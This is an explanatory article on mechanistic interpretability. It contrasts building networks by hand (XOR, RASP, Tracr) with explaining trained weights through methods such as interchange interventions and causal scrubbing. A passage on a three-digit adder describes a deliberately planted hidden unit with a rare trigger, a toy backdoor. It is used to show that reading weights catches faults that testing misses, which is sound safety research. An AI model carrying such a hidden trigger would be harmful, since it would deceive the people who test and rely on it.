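# Explaining learned weights versus building an equivalent network

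## Building a network and explaining a trained one

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. What it does depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. A person can work out the weights by hand so that the network follows a procedure they already have in mind. Far more often, the weights are set by training, an automatic process that adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs are right. Nobody picks the individual weights during training, and the trained network can work well without anyone knowing how it works.

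Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network's learned weights produce its answers. This is a different task from building a network by hand, though the two are easy to confuse because both networks may get every answer right. Researchers disagree about how far building such a network counts as explaining the trained one.

### Weights, training and accuracy

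A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The word "weights" usually covers the biases too. Perhaps the most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The architecture consists of the number of layers, their sizes and the operations they apply, all of which someone fixes before any weight has a value.

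Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which falls as the network's outputs get closer to the desired ones. A simple choice is the average squared difference between the two. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) note in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what each hidden layer should do. The hidden layers can therefore end up doing anything that lowers the loss, which is much of the reason trained networks are difficult to explain.

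Accuracy is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the output is correct. It depends on that distribution, so a network that adds numbers could be 100% accurate on two-digit sums and useless on ten-digit ones. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network, such as by fixing a unit's output at zero, to see how the network's output degrades.

### Two networks for one task

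XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It became a standard example because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. If one tries anyway, with no hidden layer and squared error as the loss, the best available weights give an output of 0.5 for every input, as Goodfellow and his co-authors show. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to remove the obstacle. Call the inputs a and b. The solution in their chapter, which may be called the sum network, is

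ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

One hidden unit adds the inputs. The other stays at zero until the sum passes 1, and the output layer then subtracts twice the excess, so that a sum of 2 comes back down to 0. The same architecture with different weights gives the difference network:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Here one unit computes how much a exceeds b, and the other computes how much b exceeds a. At most one can be above zero, and their sum is the distance between a and b.

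| a, b | XOR | ReLU(a+b) | ReLU(a+b−1) | Sum network | ReLU(a−b) | ReLU(b−a) | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0.5, 0.5 | none | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both networks classify all four XOR inputs correctly, but their hidden layers represent those inputs differently. In the sum network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values, so the output layer receives no information about which input was 1, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain distinct. In the difference network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden values, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) remain distinct.

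The same contrast appears under ablation. Fixing the second hidden unit at zero lowers accuracy to 75% in both networks, but the sum network fails on (1, 1), where it returns 2, and the difference network fails on (0, 1).

The last row of the table compares the two networks at (0.5, 0.5), where XOR has no correct value. The sum network gives 1 there and the difference network gives 0. The networks agree along all four edges of the square whose corners are the XOR inputs, but they differ at every point inside it, most of all at the centre.

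Two networks can also agree at the centre and still compute different functions. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* describes finding weights with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, instead of by insight or gradient descent. The solver looks for integer weights that make the network implement XOR. With ReLU hidden units, it found weights equivalent to ReLU(b − 2a) + ReLU(a − 2b). This network is right on all four inputs and, like the difference network, gives 0 at (0.5, 0.5). At (1, 0.5), however, it gives 0, while both of the other networks give 0.5.

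### Function, algorithm and weights

A network's function is its pairing of inputs with outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if they realise the same function across an entire input domain. By this definition, the sum network and the difference network are equivalent on the four XOR inputs but not on the square. A network's algorithm is the sequence of intermediate results by which it gets from input to output. The sum network adds and then corrects, while the difference network compares. A network's weights are the numbers it uses to carry out the algorithm.

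This division follows one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying brains, which interpretability researchers have borrowed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives his three levels as what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. The levels fit neural networks imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between the algorithm and its implementation, so an explanation may have parts that straddle the two. One can also give an algorithm for any network by listing its arithmetic: multiply by these weights, add those biases, apply ReLU, repeat. This description is accurate but explains little, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that it is all one can offer without some interpretation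 of what the intermediate values represent.

With XOR, trying an input off the list can expose the difference in algorithm, but some networks with different algorithms agree on every input. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both clip x to the range from 0 to 1, but the first needs two successive hidden layers and the second needs one hidden layer with two units. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct a starker example from a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a feed-forward chain, in which signals only travel onward. After a fixed delay the two have identical input–output behaviour, including noise, so trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Reading a single interior unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

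Trained networks also vary internally. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks on running parity, which extends XOR to a sequence by tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, they copied the activity of candidate units from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. At a threshold of 90% success, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that accuracy does not determine the internal layout. It is weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, since the same procedure might occupy two units in one network and three in another.

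### Different numbers, same algorithm

Weights can also differ when nothing of interest does. Take the sum network and list its hidden units in the opposite order, moving each unit's weights along with it:

−2 ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a + b).

Anyone comparing the two lists of weights position by position would find them different, and the computation is the same. Or double the weights going into one unit and halve the weight coming out:

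½ ReLU(2a + 2b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The hidden value is now twice as large and is weighted half as much. It carries the same information on a different scale, like a length measured in half-inches instead of inches. Any positive factor works in place of 2, provided any bias on the unit is multiplied by it too.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* notes that reordering hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged whatever the activation function. Rescaling does so only if multiplying the function's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, which is true of ReLU but not of the older S-shaped functions, sigmoid and tanh. Even one hidden layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings, and with ReLU each ordering allows a continuous range of scalings, so two networks can be the same without having the same weights.

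Two ReLU networks can compute the same function without being reordered or rescaled copies of each other. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a pair of equivalent networks with different depths, and reordering and rescaling never change the number of layers. When the architecture is fixed, a network's weights can often be recovered from its function, up to order and scale, as Rolnick and Kording (2019) found in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Some networks have further symmetries that prevent this, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce them. Recovery also depends on knowing the function over the whole input space. XOR specifies only four points, and the sum and difference networks, which share an architecture, agree on those four but are not rescaled or reordered copies of each other.

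### What training does with XOR

People chose the weights of both networks above. Goodfellow and his co-authors say they specified their solution and then showed that it had zero error. They add that gradient descent could reach the same solution, or an equivalent one depending on where it starts, but in practice it would usually not find such clean whole numbers.

Training sometimes fails to find a solution even when the architecture can represent one. The LessWrong post *investigating basin volume with xor networks* describes training networks with two hidden sigmoid units, which can represent XOR, but the runs kept getting stuck at 75% accuracy. The few that succeeded, out of 100, all used roughly the same combination of logic gates (NAND, NOR and implication), which is neither of the procedures in the table. The post attributes this uniformity to the small number of runs and suspects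 that poor starting weights caused the failures, so it is weak evidence about training in general. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) gives a firmer result. It proves that for a large class of one-dimensional problems, gradient descent will, with high probability, reach only a bad local minimum, a point that small steps cannot improve on, where the network in effect fits a straight line to nonlinear data.

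Adding a third hidden unit helped in the LessWrong experiments. The larger network reached 100% accuracy on its first run, and accuracy stayed at 100% after the author deleted one hidden unit. Over 20 runs, about 70% of the networks contained a unit that could be deleted without reducing accuracy. In at least one of the others, two hidden units computed the same thing and each supplied half of the signal. Deleting either one broke the network, but doubling the output weight of the remaining one repaired it. Someone who relied on ablation alone would have wrongly concluded that the two units did different and equally necessary jobs.

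With ReLU units, training can reach both kinds of solution. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports two trained networks with two hidden units that come close to XOR at the corners. The first-layer values are 1.220, −1.220 and 0 for one network, and 1.1426, 1.1426 and −1.1426 for the other. If the last number in each set is the bias, these values give a − b for the first network and a + b − 1 for the second, apart from scale, so the first would resemble the difference network and the second the sum network. In repeated runs from random starting points, most of the networks that converged learned the same function across the square, and a different function was the next most common result.

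### What would count as an explanation

Suppose we want to explain a trained network that always computes XOR correctly. Méloux and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and they require a mechanistic explanation to state which algorithm the network uses and which units carry out each step. Not everyone requires this, and some require more. There are currently four views of what an explanation must include.

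One view is that building a working network is enough. On this view, anyone who can set the architecture's weights so that it does the task, as with the sum network, has shown how such a network can do it, and that is the understanding worth having.

Others hold that the trained weights themselves need explaining. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights corresponding to the machine instructions. On this view, a researcher must determine whether the trained network adds or compares, match the steps of that computation to the network's units, and test the match by intervening on those units.

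A third group proposes fitting a simpler model to the trained network and studying that instead. They argue that a large network is too complicated to read directly and that a good approximation preserves what matters about it.

On the most demanding view, an explanation should let one deduce from the weights how accurate the network will be, without running it on sample inputs. This is easy for XOR because there are only four inputs to work through. When a network has too many possible inputs to list, the deduction has to rely on some structure in the weights.

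## The view that building a working network is enough

The view that building a working network is enough is close to the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "what I cannot create, I do not understand", which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) quote in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Taken literally, the remark means that understanding a thing requires being able to build it. The view needs the converse, that anyone who can build a thing understands it. This is harder to defend when the trained network may work differently inside from the one that was built.

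The best argument for this view is what hand-built networks have let researchers do. People have set weights by hand for small tasks, from adding numbers to picking the second-largest number in a list. Working out each weight separately is laborious, so researchers have automated much of the process for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Writing a transformer as a program

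A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, and each layer in turn adds to those lists. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. For every position, each of its heads calculates how much weight to give each position in the sequence, then takes a weighted average of the values there. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and is much like the small networks for XOR.

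Weiss and colleagues designed a programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations mirror these layers. Elementwise operations, such as doubling every number or testing whether each token is "x", correspond to feed-forward layers. Attention corresponds to two operations. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same token. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions that `select` marked for it. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Short RASP programs therefore describe functions that a transformer can represent easily, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out.

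To reverse the string "hey", whose positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the program first computes the string's length. It puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, averages over all positions to get 1/3, and inverts the result to get 3. For each position, it then subtracts the position's number and 1 from the length, which gives 2, 1 and 0, the positions to copy from. `select` marks them, `aggregate` copies the tokens, and the output is "yeh". The program must compute the length before it can copy, so it needs two layers, with one head in each.

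This blueprint from Weiss and colleagues specifies the number of layers and heads and the pattern each head should follow. Their work did not cover the actual weights.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing step with Tracr, a compiler that translates a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

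```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first graphs which operations depend on which. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. It turns each operation into a block of weights, using a library of hand-made parts, and assigns the blocks to layers so that none runs before its inputs are ready. Finally, it gives each variable its own places in the list of numbers at each position and writes out the weight matrices.

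For the first line of the program, the feed-forward weights act as a lookup table that writes a 1 wherever the token is "x". The second line becomes a set of attention scores, which by default are 100 for each pair of positions that `select` marks and 0 for every other pair. A transformer converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since *e*^100 is about 10^43, the marked positions share the weight equally and the others get practically none. RASP allows `select` to mark nothing, but softmax weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start marker in front of every input and gives it a score of 50, so that it gets all the weight when no other position is marked and almost none otherwise.

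The third line averages the values of `is_x` over the marked positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the compiled network computes the following:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values averaged | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The network keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the result. The first and last of its four layers do nothing, and are there because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward layers in a fixed order. Anyone who knows what each number represents can follow the whole computation by reading the numbers at each position.

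### What a construction proves

A working hand-built network shows that an architecture can represent a task. One long-standing test case is recognising balanced brackets of several types, where "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. Earlier constructions had covered only simplified versions, and a proof showed that transformers with one restricted form of attention cannot handle even two bracket types. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that handles any number of types with a fixed number of layers and heads. No level of accuracy in a trained network could have settled the question, since the network might still fail on some longer string. The program does not show how many numbers per position a real transformer would need.

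A construction gives only an upper limit on what a task requires. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained with only one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, against 99.8% with two. The attention patterns suggest that the smaller networks count how often each token occurs, which is enough to sort a list when there are few possible tokens. On reversal, however, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when they removed a layer.

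Constructions also suggest what to look for in trained networks, because they provide a specific pattern to compare the networks with. In a transformer that Weiss and colleagues trained to reverse strings, the attention head in the second layer followed the pattern in their program. The head in the first layer favoured the last position instead of averaging over all positions as the program does.

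A second hypothesis came from the way RASP programs count. To count matching tokens, a head can average over the matches and the start marker together, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. With *w* matches the average is 1/(1 + *w*), or 1/4 for three matches, so a feed-forward layer can recover the count. Other researchers had noticed that many attention heads in BERT, an early language model, sometimes put their weight on separator tokens, and had guessed that the heads were doing nothing useful in those cases. Weiss and colleagues suggest that such tokens may also help with counting. They did not test this on BERT, though it could be tested.

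### Tests with a known answer

When an interpretability method explains a trained network, researchers usually have no correct answer to check the explanation against. Lindner and colleagues compare current practice to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. With a compiled network, researchers can check the explanation against the source program.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr compiles them into. For training data, they generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new programs, the transformer reproduced 26% exactly. Another 47% of its answers differed from the original program but produced the same outputs, so 73% were functionally equivalent to the originals.

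The larger figure needs careful interpretation because matching a program's outputs is easier than finding its algorithm. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were word-for-word duplicates. Some mismatches between the original and recovered programs are harmless, however. In one case, the two differed only in how they treated negative numbers, at a step where no negative number could occur. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that two different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case no method could tell which was the source.

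A person can sometimes do this work without a trained decompiler. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of a network with about 2,500 layers of weights, which returned 0 for almost every input, and asked people to find out what it did. One solver, a university student, noticed immediately that all the weights were whole numbers, so that someone must have designed the network. The last two layers were legible by themselves. For each of 16 numbers *v*, they compared it with a fixed target *t* by computing

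ReLU(*v* − *t* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *t*) + ReLU(*v* − *t* + 1),

which is 1 when the two are equal and 0 for any other whole number. The output was nonzero only if all 16 matched.

The rest was harder. Many units only copied a value forward, and merging these and other redundant units reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Automated solvers still could not find an input that worked. The student then reasoned that the designer of a solvable puzzle that resists brute force had probably included a function that is hard to run backwards. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function (a procedure that scrambles text into a fixed-length code). He ran several common hash functions on the same inputs as the network, and only MD5 matched its outputs.

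He recognised that agreement on some inputs was not proof, and the network did differ from MD5 on inputs longer than 32 characters. To find out why, he matched the network's units to MD5's variables and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of long inputs incorrectly. Jane Street had not introduced the bug on purpose. This counts against the idea that building a network amounts to understanding it, since the builders had chosen every weight and were still surprised by what the network did.

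### Are compiled weights too tidy?

The student's best clues were whole-number weights, repeated blocks and the assumption that somebody had designed the network to be solvable. An ordinarily trained network has none of these clues. Tracr's networks also differ from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own place, whereas trained networks tend to pack many variables into overlapping directions. A method that works on compiled weights may depend on these properties. Lindner and colleagues accept this and call success on compiled networks a "minimum bar" for a method. Thurnherr and Riesen list the gap between compiled and trained weights among the obstacles to using their decompiler in practice.

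The obvious remedy is to make the compiled weights messier, which Lindner and colleagues tried by compressing each network's per-position lists into fewer numbers. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train only the compression matrix, with a penalty for departing from the original at any layer. The token-fraction network went from 14 numbers to 6 with almost no loss of performance. A sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same values. The original marked each token's target position with a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training made the source program an unreliable guide to the sorting network's internals.

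In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to stay faithful to a known program. During training, they swapped activity between runs, as He and colleagues did with the parity networks. Each part of the program corresponds to a part of the network, and the network is penalised whenever a swap in one of these parts changes the output differently from the same swap in the program. An earlier version of this technique left the rest of the network unsupervised, so it could contribute to the answer unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any swap there that changed the output.

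InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. On this benchmark, ACDC, which finds important connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. The two had performed about equally well in earlier tests on a few tasks. Some of the gap may be an artefact of the special training, which left the networks with unusually small gradients. However, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which also relies on gradients, performed about as well as ACDC. Because the networks are very small and each implements one algorithm, the benchmark is better for identifying bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

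Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used networks of this kind to calibrate a method before applying it to ordinary language models. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They made 100 network variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, and tested whether hidden values alone were enough to tell which networks shared a program. Their score is close to 1 when two networks are about as similar, up to a linear transformation, as variants of the same network. Networks that shared a program scored high. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves, and sorting programs compared with counting programs averaged 0.01.

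Sun and Toneva then studied two families of ordinarily trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits for the task. This agreement is encouraging, but the earlier findings are themselves interpretations, so the scores have not been tested against a known answer here.

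The most direct reply to the objection is *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which extracts programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. The method first rewrites the trained network as an exact program in a dialect of RASP, which requires replacing one of the network's operations with a simpler linear one. It then deletes every piece whose removal makes little difference to the output and substitutes simple standard operations where possible. For two networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string, this reduced programs of 56 lines and about 16 million lines to three lines each.

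Huang and colleagues' method found short programs only for networks that handled inputs longer than those they had trained on. It found one for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks did this, and for none of the three on which they did not. Among formal languages, such as sets of correctly bracketed strings, it worked for 9 of the 14 on which a network handled longer inputs and for none of the other three. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the extracted program was the one earlier researchers had proposed before anyone looked for it in the weights.

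This is good evidence that trained networks sometimes contain the kind of program a person would write, though there is a selection effect, since Huang and colleagues kept the network that handled longer inputs best for each task. They also counted a program as successful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, and they doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program. RASP gave them a language for writing the programs, but they had to find the programs by working through the trained weights and checking what happened when parts were removed, so their result did not come from building alone.

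### Using the transparent model instead

If hand-built models are readable and trained ones are not, another response is to avoid the unreadable ones. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasons that an explanation that approximates an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also disputes the assumption that transparent models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate.

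Rudin's transparent models are usually trained too, under constraints that keep them readable. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to transformers in *Weights to Code*. They designed a variant that training pushes towards discrete choices, so that they can extract a readable program from the trained weights.

Where a transparent model performs as well as an opaque one, the argument is persuasive, because there may be no need to explain the opaque one. The argument is weaker where no transparent model performs nearly as well. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and Lindner and colleagues say much the same of Tracr. People who use a language model still have reason to ask how its weights work, and they cannot find out from a transparent model built for some other task.

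### What building leaves open about trained weights

Lindner and colleagues describe their compiled networks as configurations of weights that "could, in principle, be learned". This claim is about what is possible, so it can be true even if training never produces anything similar. A defender of building can accept that. However, we cannot use the construction to identify the algorithm in a particular trained network without further evidence.

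*Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) shows that a task can have solutions its builder did not expect. The task was to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. Liao and colleagues expected a solution with 32 hidden units based on |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which the difference network also uses to get the distance between its inputs. They trained a second network to generate the weights, with a preference for simple patterns, and it produced the expected solution and two others. The most common of the three used the identity |*x*| = 2 ReLU(*x*) − *x*. This method needs only 17 hidden units in principle, because a single unit can do the subtraction for all 16 numbers. The third solution was a rough approximation built from randomly oriented units.

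They also trained a network on the task in the ordinary way. It was more accurate than the generated networks but much harder to interpret. Their best hypothesis is that it uses a disorderly version of the 17-unit method, with several hidden units for some inputs and connections of varying sign and strength.

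## The view that the trained weights themselves must be explained

Liao and colleagues could only guess how their ordinarily trained network works. People who want the trained weights explained think this is the question that matters, because the trained network is the one that will be used and its mistakes come from its own weights.

A trained network's method can be very different from the one a person might choose, as in the case of a network trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The problem gives a formula, which is a list of conditions that each require at least one of two things, such as "p or q" and "q or not r", and asks whether all of them can hold at once. Computer scientists have efficient methods for this, and someone building a network by hand might well use one. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found that their trained transformer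 uses a cruder method. It sorts the formula into its conditions, then tries different combinations of true and false to see whether any of them works. This is feasible because the formulas had at most five variables, which allow at most 32 combinations. With 30 variables there would be over a billion. A hand-built network that used an efficient method would therefore give the wrong idea of how well the trained network's method could handle larger problems.

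The argument is strongest for behaviour that rarely shows. Suppose a network adds three digits by computing

x + y + z + ReLU(x + y + z − 26).

The last term is zero unless all three digits are 9, when the network returns 28 instead of 27. The network is 99.9% accurate, so testing it on 100 random inputs would miss the fault nine times out of ten, whereas anyone reading the weights would find the extra unit immediately. Building a correct adder would not reveal the fault, because a correct adder has no such unit. Someone who planted the unit on purpose could have made the input that triggers it far rarer than one in a thousand.

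Knowing the parts of a network can also help us predict its mistakes. When researchers deleted an image classifier's unit for detecting right-facing animal heads and necks, the classifier misclassified animals facing right.

### Possible and actual mechanisms

Philosophers of science drew the same distinction before interpretability researchers needed it. In 2006 Carl Craver separated how-possibly models, which describe a mechanism that could produce some behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the mechanism that does produce it. One of his examples is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which predict the electrical pulse in a nerve cell very well. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured particles moving within the cell membrane when they wrote the equations, but they warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture. Later research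 explained how the membrane changes by studying the channels that let charged atoms through it.

Craver and David Kaplan made this a requirement in 2011. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model can leave out a lot of detail and still meet the requirement. By this standard, the sum network from the XOR example is a how-possibly explanation of every network that computes XOR, but a how-actually explanation only of those that add the inputs and then correct the result.

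The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point about computer models of the mind in a 1984 book. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn thought a program could explain a person's thinking only if it was strongly equivalent to it. Since nobody could watch the steps of a thought, he relied on indirect evidence, such as how much longer people take as a problem gets harder.

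A feed-forward network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so timing it reveals little. Researchers can learn more by swapping values between runs, as He and colleagues did in their parity experiment.

### Swapping values between runs

Take an ordinary network that adds three digits, without the faulty extra unit. Someone proposes that a hidden unit, h, holds x + y and that the output layer then adds z. To test this, run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, say (4, 5, 9). Then run the base input again, but replace the value of h with the value it had on the source input. This is called an interchange intervention. If the proposal is right, h now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the output layer adds the 3 from the base input, and the network returns 12. Other arrangements would give other answers:

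| What h holds | Value on (1, 2, 3) | Value on (4, 5, 9) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 | 9 | **12** |
| y + z | 5 | 14 | **15** |
| x + y + z | 6 | 18 | **18** |
| Nothing the output layer uses | any | any | **6** |

We can tell the four networks apart with the swap, whatever scale the unit uses, but not by their accuracy, because all four return 6 for (1, 2, 3) without intervention.

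One swap is not enough to show what h holds. If the source input had been (4, 5, 6), the network would have output 12 whether h held x + y or y + z. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy. If h held y + z, predictions based on x + y would match the output for only 6.7% of all pairs of inputs.

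Starting in 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general theory, causal abstraction, around tests of this kind. In this theory, an explanation is a small causal model with a map from each of its variables to the corresponding parts of the network. The explanation is valid if intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the small model.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, reverses the test by making swaps that should have no effect if the explanation is right. If h depends only on x + y, we can replace its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (3, 0, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the output should still be 6. If h instead held y + z, the output would become 9. Researchers also replace everything the explanation calls irrelevant with values from randomly chosen inputs, then measure how much of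 the network's performance remains.

Both methods are far more demanding than comparing outputs, but they are only as thorough as the inputs they use. In the faulty adder, if h holds x + y and the extra unit reads the three digits directly, an explanation that leaves out the extra unit fails the interchange test only when the base input is (9, 9, 9), so it scores 99.9%.

### Checking each step

Palumbo and colleagues object that both methods mainly compare final outputs, so an explanation might predict the result of every swap even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's. They propose four axioms for checking the steps as well, drawing on a field of computer science that analyses programs by running simplified versions of them.

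They start by cutting the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. Two translations connect them. Abstraction turns the network's numbers into the explanation's symbols, and concretisation turns the symbols back into numbers. In the adder, abstraction would read h and report "x + y is 9", and concretisation would take that statement and set h accordingly. The axioms then require the following, each on all but a small share ε of inputs:

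1. After any number of steps, the network's translated state equals the explanation's state.
2. Each step of the explanation, starting from the network's own translated state, gives the network's next translated state.
3. If the explanation does the first few steps and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
4. If the explanation does a single step and the network does all the others, the output stays the same.

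The second and fourth axioms test each step alone, while the first and third test whole sequences. Testing whole sequences matters because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the sequence could be wrong on as many as 10%, and with a hundred steps it could be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition gave the kind of evidence that the second and fourth axioms require, but not the kind that the first and third require.

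The axioms are easy to check by running the network on test inputs, which don't need correct answers, and counting how often each equation fails. The sample size limits what this can show. If none of 3,000 random inputs breaks an axiom, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, which is the error rate of an explanation that overlooks the fault in the adder. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as a minimum that may not always be sufficient, and other researchers have shown that several different algorithms can sometimes pass tests of this general kind on the same network.

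### Rebuilding the curve detectors

Someone who wants the trained weights explained may still find it useful to build an equivalent network. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. One of its early layers contains a family of about ten units, usually called neurons, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons because researchers disagreed over whether networks contain meaningful parts. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layer detects edges, and curves are only a modest step further. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they like.

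*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives several kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Adjusting an image to make one of the neurons respond as strongly as possible produced a picture of curves. The photographs that excited a neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. Rotating such a photograph made the neuron gradually stop responding, and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond instead.

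The weights suggested how a curve detector works. Much of its input comes from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of these to the later neuron, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the curve, so the later neuron responds most when the cruder detector finds a piece of curve at every point along it. Earlier layers follow a similar pattern, with edge filters feeding short-line detectors, which in turn feed detectors for longer lines and the cruder curves.

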